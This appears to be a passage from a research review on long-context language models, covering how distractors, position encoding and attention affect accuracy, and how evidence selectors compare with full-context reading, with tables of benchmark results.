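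Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test of competing values in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, using a prompt that always determines the answer. It assigns one word to a first key and another word to a second key, repeats the second word through the filler, and then asks for the first key's word. Qwen2.5-3B got 20% right with 256 tokens of filler and none with 1,024. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 99% to 46% over the same range, while Gemma-2-2B still scored 99.8% at 1,024. Competition can evidently make a small model fail on an unambiguous question, but models of similar size differ greatly.

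### Why masking differs from deleting

The masked condition may not isolate the effect of length, even though the reader sees only the evidence and the question. Liu repeated it on MMLU and found an effect similar to that of Du and colleagues, a loss of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Liu also compared masked with visible filler, which Du and colleagues had not done. In the lookup task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96% to 99% with the neutral filler visible and 48% to 54% with the same filler masked. Both contexts have the same length, so length cannot explain the difference.

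The likely cause is the way models represent position. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query and a key are $m$ tokens apart, their score before scaling is

$$s(m) = \sum_n |q_n|\,|k_n| \cos(\theta_n + m\,\omega_n)$$

where $|q_n|$ and $|k_n|$ are the lengths of the $n$-th pairs, $\theta_n$ is the angle between them before rotation and $\omega_n$ is the speed at which that pair rotates. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) gives the speeds as $B^{-n/h}$ for a head with $h$ pairs and a fixed base $B$, so some pairs turn quickly and others very slowly. The same evidence therefore gets a different score at a distance of 10 tokens than at 30,000, and training has to teach the model to cope with each distance.

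Training provides few examples of long distances between tokens. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) points out that in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, a distance of 2,047 occurs only once, while a distance of 1 occurs 2,047 times. Most training documents are also short, which makes long distances even rarer. Mohsin and colleagues say this imbalance is why most open models can use well under half of their nominal context.

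Rare distances can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence was equally far away when the filler was visible. In ordinary text, a token can attend to tokens at every distance back to the start of the sequence. With masked filler, the question's tokens can attend to a few close neighbours and to the evidence, but to nothing in the gap of up to 30,000 positions between them, a pattern that no training text has. Visible filler may also help by relaying information, since its tokens can attend to the evidence and later tokens can attend to them.

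Whitespace is not a neutral control either. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% with the filler masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Thousands of consecutive spaces are also unlike ordinary text. Karim and colleagues found a similar effect when they filled the gap with a single repeated token. At a distance of 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B scored 3%, against 99.9% with more varied filler that kept repeating the wrong answer. The two conditions Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting may therefore be unusually hard for reasons other than length.

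Dropping passages from a reader's stored keys and values after it has processed them leaves the same kind of gap if the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers. Hard extraction avoids this gap because the reader receives a new, short prompt with consecutive positions.

### Attention mass as a predictor of error

Liu also tested whether attention to the evidence predicts errors. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence when it appeared alone, then recorded the share of their attention that went from the last token of each prompt to the evidence. Over 126,473 trials with five models, the logarithm of that share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of the context length.

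Those contexts ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, so length could explain little of the variation. But attention still explained more than length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accounting for 32% of the variation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 2% for length.

Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, roughly half its share in a short context, then rose steeply as the share fell further. On the fitted line for this model, halving the share cuts the probability of the correct code to about a fifth.

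Attention mass mainly separates contexts with a rival code from contexts without one. Among contexts with no rival, it explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, although there was little loss to explain. Attention mass would be a weaker warning signal in a system whose passages rarely contradict each other.

Liu never altered the attention weights, so the study shows only a correlation. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) did intervene, blocking all attention from the answer options to the context, and the average accuracy of 21 models fell from 69% to 42%. The models need that attention, but blocking it completely is much cruder than the partial dilution that Liu measured.

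Karim and colleagues found that a model can answer wrongly even when attention has retrieved the evidence, so low attention mass is only one of several causes of error. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word, they trained a simple classifier to read the correct one from the model's final layer. With 256 tokens of filler, the classifier was right 74% of the time, against 2% by chance, so the evidence had reached the last token. They then copied the output of individual layers from successful runs into failing ones. In all three model families they tried, some late attention layers restored the right answer, while the last feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, pushed towards the wrong one.

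### What remains of the length claim

For looking up a single fact, the evidence favours Liu. Plain filler generally lowers accuracy only slightly, as it did for a much larger reader, Qwen3-Next-80B, on the real questions that Gao and colleagues used. However, Qwen2.5-7B lost a good deal of accuracy to random passages at 128,000 tokens.

Liu accepts that length may matter for reasoning, and the MMLU test with visible neutral text, which stopped at 4,096 tokens, does not settle the question. In Du and colleagues' experiments, essays that offered no rival answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12 points on GSM8K and 24 on MMLU at 30,000 tokens. The 85-point loss on variable sums is less informative about length, because 47 of the 50 variables in the evidence are distractors.

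Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, kept each GSM8K problem whole and surrounded it with up to 64,000 tokens of filler. With 64,000 tokens of Wikipedia and news text before the problem, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90%, compared with 92% without filler, and only one of the five models tested lost more than 2 points. Moving the problem to the middle of the text lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 30 points, while three of the others stayed within 4 points of their scores with the problem at the end. Position therefore affected Qwen2.5-7B far more than length did. Each setting had only 50 problems, but a 30-point drop is far larger than chance would explain, and a second random sample gave a similar result.

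Competing filler reduced accuracy much more than neutral filler. MiMo-v2-Flash solved every problem placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 8% when the surrounding text was other maths problems with worked solutions. Across the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models tested to within 4 points of their end-position accuracy. Three of the four newer models coped with surrounding solved problems at 64,000 tokens, but all four lost 18 to 54 points when the surrounding problems were unsolved. Some of that loss may come from confusion about which question to answer.

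Recent larger models show weaker effects of both length and competition. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over graphs, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The type of distractor made no clear difference. But a test that starts at 200,000 tokens cannot detect a decline at shorter lengths. *MUDDLE* (2026) matched random and on-topic documents for length and found that gpt-5-mini scored about as well with random documents as with no distractors, and slightly worse with on-topic ones.

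### What each account implies for extraction

If length causes the harm, a crude selector is good enough as long as it keeps the evidence. The filtering tests of Gao and colleagues partly fit this account, since removing random passages helped small readers as much as removing related ones until few related passages remained. The fixed-length test of Repantis and colleagues also partly fits, since using weaker competitors recovered less than a quarter of the loss. But careless shortening also deletes evidence. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) compared indiscriminate cutting with removing only distractors, using three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and GPT-5.5. The two methods led to different, sometimes opposite, conclusions about whether a shorter context helps.

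If the harm comes from competition, a selector's margin between the evidence and its closest competitors matters more than how much text it deletes. In Liu's 32,000-token contexts, a selector that kept every sentence about the river and nothing else would remove about 98% of the text. But it would keep all fifty competing codes, so the reader model would do little better than before.

When the competitors are conflicting distractors, a better margin may not help either. The system needs information beyond the sentences, such as a date or the reliability of the source. Liu recommends resolving contradictions before the text reaches the model. A selector that keeps only its best-scoring span may make things worse, because it removes the disagreement that the reader model could otherwise have reported.

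## How reliably selectors find the evidence as candidates multiply

In the capacity model of Lu and colleagues, the selector has the same recall with ten candidates as with ten thousand. Whether real selectors behave this way depends partly on how much of the retrieved text they process when they score a span.

### Three ways to score a span

A selector can score each span alone (isolated scoring), judge one span per pass with all $K$ candidates in view (contextual scoring), or score all $K$ in a single pass (joint scoring). In contextual scoring, both the number of passes and the length of each pass grow with $K$, so compute grows with $K^2$. Compute for the other two methods grows roughly in proportion to $K$.

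Dasgupta and colleagues compared isolated, contextual and joint scoring on 855 questions from QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many correct answers. Each question had about 57 candidate spans of up to three sentences. For isolated scoring, they applied rerankers to single spans. For contextual and joint scoring, they used a 4.5-billion-parameter decision model, a language model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question instead of writing text.

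| Selector | Scoring | Evidence recall, 512-token budget | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Input tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | isolated | 18.7% | 33.2% | 52.3% | 6,664 | 0.7 |
| BGE reranker | isolated | 23.0% | 37.6% | 54.6% | 7,046 | 0.3 |
| Decision model, untrained for this task | contextual | 31.7% | 48.4% | 62.4% | 293,296 | 20.1 |
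| Same model, untrained | joint | 27.6% | 42.8% | 57.9% | 11,411 | 0.9 |
| Same model, trained to select evidence | joint | 36.6% | 54.7% | 67.8% | 11,411 | 0.9 |

With the untrained model, contextual scoring found 4 to 6 percentage points more of the evidence than joint scoring but read 26 times as many tokens. With 1,000 spans of the same length, contextual scoring would need about 92 million tokens per question and joint scoring about 200,000. Training made joint scoring better than contextual scoring without increasing the number of tokens it read per question.

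The recall figures look low partly because the search found only 76% of the evidence, which limits recall in every row. The trained model's figures may be inflated, because some of its training data came from QAMPARI and the test questions overlap with those the researchers used to choose the final version.

Joint scoring can also do worse than scoring each span alone. On 200 claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVEROUS, the untrained model recalled 81.4% of the evidence with contextual scoring, 74.3% with isolated scoring and 67.6% with joint scoring.

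### Adding distractors to the pool

Dasgupta and colleagues then varied the size of the pool. Each pool had three evidence spans and $K-3$ distractors, and the model scored all $K$ candidates in one request. The evidence was always present, so search errors could not affect the results.

The measure here is AUROC, the chance that a selector scores an evidence span above a distractor, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Adding more distractors of the same difficulty does not change AUROC, so a falling value means the selector itself is getting worse at telling evidence from distractors.

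The table gives the AUROC on QAMPARI for several versions of the model.

| Training | $K$ = 8 | $K$ = 128 | $K$ = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.785 | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| One span per request | 0.858 | 0.772 | 0.756 |
| Joint requests of up to 16 spans | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| Joint requests of 8 to 128 spans | 0.900 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| Final version, trained four times as long | 0.910 | 0.945 | 0.954 |

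The final version's lead over the untrained model grows from 0.125 at $K = 8$ to 0.271 at $K = 256$. Training on one span at a time raised every score, but scores still fell just as steeply as $K$ grew. Training on joint requests of at most 16 spans removed the decline, even at $K = 256$. The single-span version was trained only on QAMPARI and the joint versions on three datasets, but the difference in slope is large enough that it probably comes from the joint training.

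One of the training recipes also used three evidence spans and $K-3$ distractors, so the QAMPARI test closely resembles training. FEVEROUS is a fairer test because the model never trained on it. From $K = 8$ to $K = 128$, the untrained model's score fell from 0.893 to 0.771, while the trained model's rose from about 0.94 to 0.96.

Even with a steady AUROC, more distractors outrank the evidence as the pool grows. Under a fixed token budget, the trained selector therefore still loses some evidence, though more slowly than the untrained one.

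As in the reader experiments, the untrained model's decline could come from the length of the input or from its content. Going from 8 spans to 128 without extra text lowered AUROC from 0.800 to 0.652. When Dasgupta and colleagues added up to 14,000 irrelevant tokens without adding any spans to judge, AUROC at $K = 128$ rose to 0.690. They attribute most of the decline to the number of decisions, but more decisions also meant more competing spans, and the test used only 15 questions.

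### Larger models and smaller groups

Joint scoring seems to be hard mainly for small models. *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) tested how well models of several sizes re-sort the top 100 keyword-search results on ten collections. The table gives the average nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the first ten. The original keyword-search order scored 43.2. The decision models all come from one family, Kev, and the rerankers trained on relevance labels start from models of the same size.

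| Parameters | Reranker, isolated | Decision model, isolated | Decision model, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 56.1 | 27.3 | 15.1 |
| 0.8 billion | 57.1 | 34.2 | 27.9 |
| 4 billion | 58.7 | 49.9 | 48.2 |
| 8 billion | 59.4 | 51.7 | 38.7 |
| 9 billion | 59.0 | 49.9 | 48.3 |
| 27 billion | 59.6 | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Joint scoring lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 13 points, to below that of the original keyword order. At 27 billion parameters, joint scoring matched or slightly beat isolated scoring. The trained rerankers, which score one passage at a time, did nearly as well at 0.6 billion parameters as at 27 billion. However, each passage's relevance is labeled separately in these collections, so a selector gains little from seeing the other passages. On QAMPARI and FEVEROUS, where the candidates are sentences, short runs of sentences or table cells, the trained joint selector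 beat Qwen3-Reranker-4B at every budget.

Another way to avoid the decline is to split the pool. In *Retriever-Free Retrieval*, Wan, Jünger and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a commercial decision model, without training it for the task. They split pools of 200 passages for questions from Natural Questions into requests of different sizes. Jev ranked an evidence passage first for 47.8% of questions when it scored each passage alone and for 54.3% with 50 passages per request. Larger requests did not improve on this. Splitting made the top rank less reliable but did not change recall in the top ten, which matters more for hard extraction because the reader can find the evidence in a short list itself.

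Dasgupta and colleagues also had to split the largest pools. The FEVEROUS pools averaged 343 candidates, and the model scored them in groups of at most 200 and merged the scores. The researchers note that scores from different groups may not be fully comparable, because each span's score depends on which other spans were in the same request. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), putting many questions in one prompt was as accurate as asking them separately, but the answers changed with the order of the questions, even after training on shuffled orders.

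Wan and colleagues extended the splitting to 2.68 million Wikipedia paragraphs. Jev first chose among 1,000 clusters of pages, then among the pages in those clusters, then among their paragraphs. It could not recover anything it dropped at an earlier level. With 15% of the clusters kept, recall in the top ten was 86.2%, against 84.5% when Jev scored every page title, and the search cost a fifth as much. With 1% kept, recall fell to 63.7%. These figures come from 100 questions, so the 1.7-point difference means little, but the drop to 63.7% is too large to be chance.

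Other attempts to rank more candidates have brought limited gains. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), doubling the pool from 50 to 100 passages recovered only eight more known matches, and the effect on the final ranking was too small to distinguish from zero. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) reports that answers stopped improving at about 30 reranked documents on one dataset and 40 on another, and sometimes got worse beyond that. *When Rerankers Work Together* (2026) found that running a low-compute trained selector before a more precise one kept more evidence than the precise selector alone, although the precise selector sometimes discarded evidence that the first had kept. When keyword search was the first stage, the final quality fell.

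The assumption of constant recall is roughly right for a trained joint selector with up to a few hundred candidates, provided the token budget isn't tight. Grouping the candidates can greatly extend that range, but only if each stage keeps far more of them than it needs.

### From spans kept to complete sets

The table gives the trained selector's evidence recall and complete-set coverage on three datasets that were not in its training data: FEVEROUS, the financial reports of MultiHiertt and the legal contracts of CUAD.

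| Dataset | Candidates per question | Evidence spans per question | Recall at 128 / 512 / 2,048 tokens | Complete sets at 128 / 512 / 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 343 | 3.9 | 50% / 85% / 96% | 27% / 70% / 90% |
| MultiHiertt | 119 | 3.4 | 64% / 85% / 93% | 32% / 58% / 76% |
| CUAD | 166 | 2.3 | 68% / 87% / 94% | 58% / 80% / 90% |

The largest pools did not give the worst results. FEVEROUS has almost three times as many candidates as MultiHiertt, yet at 2,048 tokens the selector chose all the evidence for 90% of FEVEROUS claims and only 76% of MultiHiertt's financial questions. Part of the MultiHiertt shortfall came from the search, which found only 94% of the evidence, so the selector's 93% recall was close to the maximum possible. At the same budget, the untrained joint model chose all the evidence for 48% of FEVEROUS claims and the isolated Qwen3 reranker for 80%.

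Dasgupta and colleagues also tested how selection affects answers, using a reader with about 120 billion parameters. On MuSiQue, with a budget of 128 tokens, the reader answered 48.7% of questions correctly with the trained selector and 19.3% with whole passages chosen by the Qwen3 reranker. These results don't show how either method compares with full-context reading. Most of the gain came without training, by selecting sentences instead of passages. The same reranker reached 39.7% when it selected single sentences, presumably because 128 tokens hold about one passage but several sentences from different ones.

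At 2,048 tokens the trained selector lost its advantage, with 56.8% accuracy against 56.6% for whole passages. The MuSiQue pools average only 75 sentences, so a budget that large leaves little to cut. Coverage also predicts accuracy poorly on these questions. At 512 tokens, training multiplied the share of complete evidence sets by about 31 but raised accuracy only from 47.1% to 55.7%. The pools contain about ten evidence sentences per question, probably because every sentence in a supporting paragraph counts as evidence, and a reader doesn't need them all.

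### Relevant passages and useful ones

Most selectors learn to predict whether a passage is relevant, but a relevant passage may not help the reader model. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) found only a small positive correlation between the retrieved documents' relevance and the gain in answer quality, and the correlation weakened as the number of documents grew. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), signals available before the reader answers became worse predictors of answer quality as the context grew from 2 to 10 documents.

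In *Less is More for RAG*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link between relevance scores and answer quality. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,724 questions, starting from the same five keyword-search results per question and changing only their order or removing some. The reranker with the best relevance score (nDCG of 0.101) produced a word-overlap F1 of 0.230, the same as the original order. Their own method had the worst relevance score, 0.046, and the best F1, 0.268. But all the rerankers passed the same five passages to the model, so this result mostly means the order of five passages hardly matters. The very low relevance scores also suggest that the labels mark few of the retrieved passages as relevant.

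One method scores each passage by its effect on the reader model. It has the reader answer without any passage, then with each passage alone, and measures how spread out the next-word probabilities are each time. It keeps only the passages that reduce this spread by at least a set threshold. Across five datasets, average F1 with up to five passages rose from 0.288 to 0.322, while the input shrank from 837 tokens to 203.

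Those token counts imply that fewer than one passage in five survived. When the reader could receive only one passage, it must have received none for roughly two thirds of the questions. Part of the gain may come from letting the model answer from memory when the search results were poor, but the main comparison doesn't include a run without passages to check this. The method also favours passages that make the reader more certain, even if they are wrong, such as one that confidently names the wrong river.

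In *Context-Picker*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) count a passage as useful if removing it makes a model's answer wrong. For each training question, they retrieve passages by searching with both the question and its correct answer, and have a model answer from them. If a judge model marks the answer wrong, they discard the question. Otherwise they remove one passage at a time and have the model answer again, leaving the passage out if the answer is still right. They stop when removing any remaining passage would make the answer wrong.

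The result is a smallest sufficient set for one particular model. In the Olympics example, a model that has learned where the 2012 Games took place would answer correctly without the London sentence, so the procedure would remove it. A selector trained on such sets could drop sentences needed by a reader model that hasn't learned those facts.

One selector is trained in two stages. The first rewards it for finding all the passages needed to answer and tolerates extras, and the second allows fewer extras. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the full method reached 70.6% accuracy, against 62.2% for giving the model the top 100 passages. Without the first stage, it reached 56.5%. The second stage can remove too many passages. It raised accuracy on MuSiQue from 47.6% to 52.2% but lowered it on MultiFieldQA from 87.3% to 82.5%, below the 85.7% from giving the model the top five passages.

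How much missing evidence hurts answer quality depends on the strength of the reader model. Li and Ouyang simulated hundreds of selectors and found that with GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, recall was the best single predictor of answer quality. Removing distractors at the same recall helped only slightly, and it made answers worse when recall was low. With the much weaker Mistral 7B, the best predictor was the selector's F1, which penalizes both kept distractors and lost evidence. If the pattern holds for current models, their selectors should lean further towards recall, even if that means keeping more distractors.

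They also tested incomplete evidence labels by removing one evidence sentence per question from the HotpotQA labels, which lowered the average from 2.4 sentences to 1.4. With GPT-4o-mini, a selector that followed the remaining labels perfectly did worse than no selection.

### Evidence that only makes sense together

Grouping works well when each passage can be judged on its own, but it can separate spans that depend on each other. If a selector splits 200 candidates at random into four groups of 50, the London sentence and the Thames sentence land in the same group about 25% of the time. Otherwise the selector has to judge the Thames sentence without seeing the London sentence. Wan and colleagues sometimes score the remaining candidates together afterwards, but this helps only if the Thames sentence gets through the first round.

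Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, score whole sets of passages instead. They train the scorer to rank any set with all the evidence above any set missing some of it, even if the complete set also contains a distractor. $K$ passages form $2^K - 1$ sets, which is more than a billion for $K = 30$, so their search starts with single passages, keeps the best few, adds one passage to each and rescores every enlarged set as a whole. This should find the Thames sentence once the London sentence is in the set, but at least one piece of the evidence has to score well on its own. Set scoring had its largest advantage over passage scoring when little of the evidence connected directly to the question. Combining the two did better than passage scoring alone.

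A retrieval system can also work out the links between passages before any question arrives. In *Retrieving Complementary Evidence for Multi-Hop RAG with Semantic Gain Graphs*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge how much new information each passage adds to its neighbours. Following these links instead of similarity-based ones raised recall in the top ten by an average of 4.3 points across three multi-hop datasets.

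Any selector that answers in one pass may fail on longer chains of reasoning. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) sorted 1,131 decisions by how many tokens of reasoning they required. Jev was right on 99% of those that needed fewer than 250 tokens and 50% of those that needed more than 4,000. The river question is presumably at the easy end, but a question that requires a calculation to identify the next document may not be.

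Dropping needed evidence does not always make answers less accurate. In *AdaGATE*, Guo, Wang and Wang (2026) tested several selection methods on 200 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs two documents, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. One method asked a language model for the fewest entities needed to answer and gave the reader one document on average. It kept about 42% of the evidence, yet reached 68.5% accuracy after three rounds of searching. Another method gave the reader 8.6 documents, kept 82% of the evidence and reached 69.0%. GPT-4o-mini probably filled many of the gaps from memory, since it had answered a third of Li and Ouyang's HotpotQA questions exactly without any passages. It could not do that for a company's internal documents, where dropping half the evidence should reduce accuracy far more.

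## Extraction and full-context reading compared on the same questions

Whether extraction does better depends on the selector and the reader together, so the most direct evidence comes from studies that answer the same questions both ways. The comparison also depends on what the selector chooses from. If a search has already returned passages and the only choice is whether to trim them, $P(R)$ is the same for both methods. If the source is a document that fits in the context window, full-context reading includes all of its evidence, but also all of its noise. If the selector searches a collection too large to read, it can lose the evidence before any trimming starts, while the full-context reader usually gets a smaller set of documents that the experimenters picked because it contains the evidence.

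### Trimming passages that a search has returned

Lu and colleagues report the largest gain for extraction. They froze the reader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and changed only its input, from full retrieved documents to the spans their selector copied out. Average accuracy on six question sets rose from 19.1% to 33.0%. They trained the selector on data from two of the six, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but average accuracy on the other four rose almost as much, from 20.7% to 33.6%.

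The full-document scores are suspiciously low, though. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests Qwen2.5 models on three of the same question sets. Its extractor, EviOmni, receives five Wikipedia passages from an embedding search, reasons about them and writes the evidence. The reader then answers from that evidence alone. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the 7-billion-parameter readers in both studies. The EviOmni columns give exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference answer.

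| Question set | Lu and colleagues, full documents | Lu and colleagues, extracted spans | EviOmni study, no passages | EviOmni study, five full passages | EviOmni study, extracted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.4 | 32.8 | 25.0 | 48.8 | 47.0 |
| TriviaQA | 40.8 | 57.5 | 47.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| HotpotQA | 18.3 | 30.6 | 18.0 | 25.8 | 28.0 |

On Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues' reader scored about half as much with full documents as the other study's reader scored with no passages. Prompts, search engines and scoring may differ between the studies, but passages nearly doubled the other reader's score, so a reader given full documents should not have scored so low. Lu and colleagues' baseline looks like a model answering from memory, and much of their 13.9-point gain may come from that. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, their reader scored lower with extracted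 evidence than the other study's reader did with untrimmed passages.

Extraction scores about the same as the sounder full-passage baseline. EviOmni lowered the 7-billion-parameter reader's score by 1.8 points on Natural Questions and 0.6 on TriviaQA and raised it by 2.2 on HotpotQA, with 17 to 18 times less text. The 1.5-billion-parameter reader's scores changed less, falling by 0.8 points on Natural Questions and 0.2 on TriviaQA and rising by 1.3 on HotpotQA, with 33 to 39 times less text. The test sets have between 3,600 and 11,300 questions, so the larger differences are probably real. Six other ways of shortening the passages all scored below the full passages on Natural Questions and TriviaQA at both model sizes.

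EviOmni's training explains part of its advantage over those six. The model answers each question three times: from the passages plus its reasoning, from the extracted evidence alone, and from everything together. It earns rewards for each answer's word overlap with the correct one, for short evidence, and for the right format. For the evidence-only answer, the researchers delete the passages from the input instead of masking them, because tokens written after the passages already contain information from them. Reasoning before extraction also helps the model keep the answer in the evidence. In a preliminary test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions whose passages contained the answer, the extracted evidence also contained it 75% of the time on Natural Questions with reasoning first and 71% without. On HotpotQA the figures were 68% and 61%.

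EviOmni's gain on HotpotQA may come from reasoning during extraction rather than from deleting text. EviOmni doesn't have to copy word for word, so the text it passes to the reader can include a partly worked-out answer. Simply prompting a model to reason before extracting also beat using the full passages on HotpotQA, by 1.4 points with the larger model. The full-passage reader had no such step before answering.

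The same study adds up to eight random passages to the five retrieved ones. Such a test could show extraction's lead growing with $N$, but this one compares EviOmni only with another extraction method, not with a model that reads the full passages.

*Ext2Gen* (Song, Choi and Kim, 2025) went further, with up to 25 irrelevant chunks. For each of 1,000 questions, an embedding search returned a set of chunks, a language model removed any that contained the answer, and the researchers shuffled the one relevant chunk in with the rest. The prompt tells the model to quote the relevant sentences and then answer. The score averages four measures of answer quality. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.644 with the relevant chunk alone and 0.536 with the irrelevant ones added. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it scored 0.644 with the irrelevant chunks included.

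The apparent full recovery may overstate the gain in resistance to noise, because two of the four measures reward wording close to the reference answer, which training can teach separately. When GPT-4o judged whether answers were correct, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.8% with the relevant chunk alone, 73.3% with noise, and 86.0% after training, so training recovered about two thirds of the loss. Llama-3.2-3B scored 87.7%, 59.5% and 75.0%, recovering a little over half.

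Ext2Gen isn't hard extraction either, since the passages stay in the prompt while the model quotes from them. Quoting first did not protect the untrained model from noise, and the trained model did only slightly worse when it skipped that step. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the model learning to ignore noise, which is evidence for soft attention, at least in trained models.

Judging by the untrained scores, if the reader knew none of the answers beforehand, a selector that passed on only the relevant chunk would have to find it for 80% of questions to match the 8-billion-parameter model reading everything, and for 68% with the smaller model. For questions about images, *Progressive Multimodal Search and Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports 86.6% accuracy with only the text that contains the evidence, 78.7% with retrieved image-text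 pairs added, and 72.5% with text from a Google search added as well. A perfect selector would gain 14 points there, and, on the same assumption, one that found the evidence for 84% of questions would match reading everything.

### Selecting from text that fits in the window

Xu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era*, tested four large models from 2026 on the same questions, giving each model either a complete document or a selection from it. Their selector, TreeFuse, uses a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which reads the whole document once. It divides the document into a tree of sections and writes a title, a summary and a list of facts for each. For each question, the same model rates every section from 0 to 10 using those descriptions and the section's place in the tree. A keyword search over individual sentences adds sections that contain a close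 match, such as a name or number that the summary left out. TreeFuse then adds the parent sections of the chosen sections and gives the answer model the original text, without the summaries.

The table shows scores averaged over the four answer models (Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3). The first three columns give word-overlap F1 on questions about scientific papers (Qasper) and on two multi-hop question sets. The LaRA column gives accuracy on 887 questions about books, papers and financial reports.

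| Input to the answer model | Qasper | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | LaRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 49.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 80.2 |
| TreeFuse | 50.3 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 80.6 |
| HiChunk (retrieves sections of a hierarchy) | 48.9 | 66.6 | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| BRIEF-Pro (writes a short version) | 48.4 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 72.4 |
| Provence (deletes sentences) | 47.2 | 66.0 | 61.8 | 72.9 |
| LongLLMLingua (deletes tokens) | 27.2 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
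| LongRefiner (refines a document outline) | 30.5 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 40.9 |

TreeFuse scored an average of 1.72 points higher than full-document reading on the first three sets, using 58.55% less text, and 0.4 points higher on LaRA, using 43.87% less. All five competing methods scored below full-document reading on all four sets, which suggests that a typical off-the-shelf selector makes a strong reader's answers worse.

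A gain of 1.72 points is also small enough to call for caution. In one test with Qwen3.8-Max, the researchers added random sections from the same document to those the model had rated highly. The score on the two multi-hop sets fell from 80.3 to 78.4, below the 79.9 for the full document, even though the full document contains all of that text and more. Either separate sections are harder to read than a continuous document, or differences of a point or two are partly noise.

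TreeFuse's evidence recall is also odd, because its selection contained all the annotated evidence for only 12.8% of HotpotQA questions, yet the readers did better with it than with the full text. The rule for matching evidence may be too strict, or the readers may have already known many of the answers. On 2WikiMultihopQA, HiChunk had higher complete-set coverage than TreeFuse (55.1% against 41.3%) but lower scores, which would make sense if readers benefit from less noise as well as from complete evidence.

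Only the large answer model reads less text. Another model still reads the whole document to build the tree and rates every section for each question. The tree can be reused for many questions about the same document, but the method relies on a selector that has already read the full context.

*SAGE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model's attention to select the parts of a document that a larger model reads. The small model processes the document in chunks, each followed by the question, and generates nothing. Each document token's score is the sum of the attention it receives from the question's tokens across layers and heads. A short final chunk has fewer tokens to share the attention, which inflates their scores, so SAGE scales each chunk's scores by its length. It also subtracts the attention pattern from a contrasting question, which removes headings and boilerplate that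 attract attention whatever the question is. The larger model then receives the highest-scoring stretches. With a budget of 10% of the text, SAGE ranked fourth on the public leaderboard of QuALITY-hard, a reading-comprehension test on long documents. Systems on the leaderboard use different readers, so the rank doesn't show what the same reader would have scored on the full text.

Embedding search often does worse than attention at finding the text that answers a question. For example, if the question is who wrote a paper, the closest chunks tend to come from the reference list, which is full of author names, while the answer is in the header.

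Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, measured the damage that problem can do. They hid one research paper among ten others from the same field and asked a question that identifies it by the first author's surname or a few words of the title. The full-context reader received all eleven papers. The other method used only the three paragraphs from the same eleven papers that best matched the question, either alone or with the paper's title, abstract and section headings added back. The table gives a language-model judge's scores, where 1 is perfect, on the 38 questions that have an answer.

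| Reader | All eleven papers | Three paragraphs | Three paragraphs with title, abstract and headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.553 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.671 | 0.500 | 0.539 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.697 | 0.474 | 0.566 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.592 | 0.513 | 0.474 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.658 | 0.487 | 0.539 |

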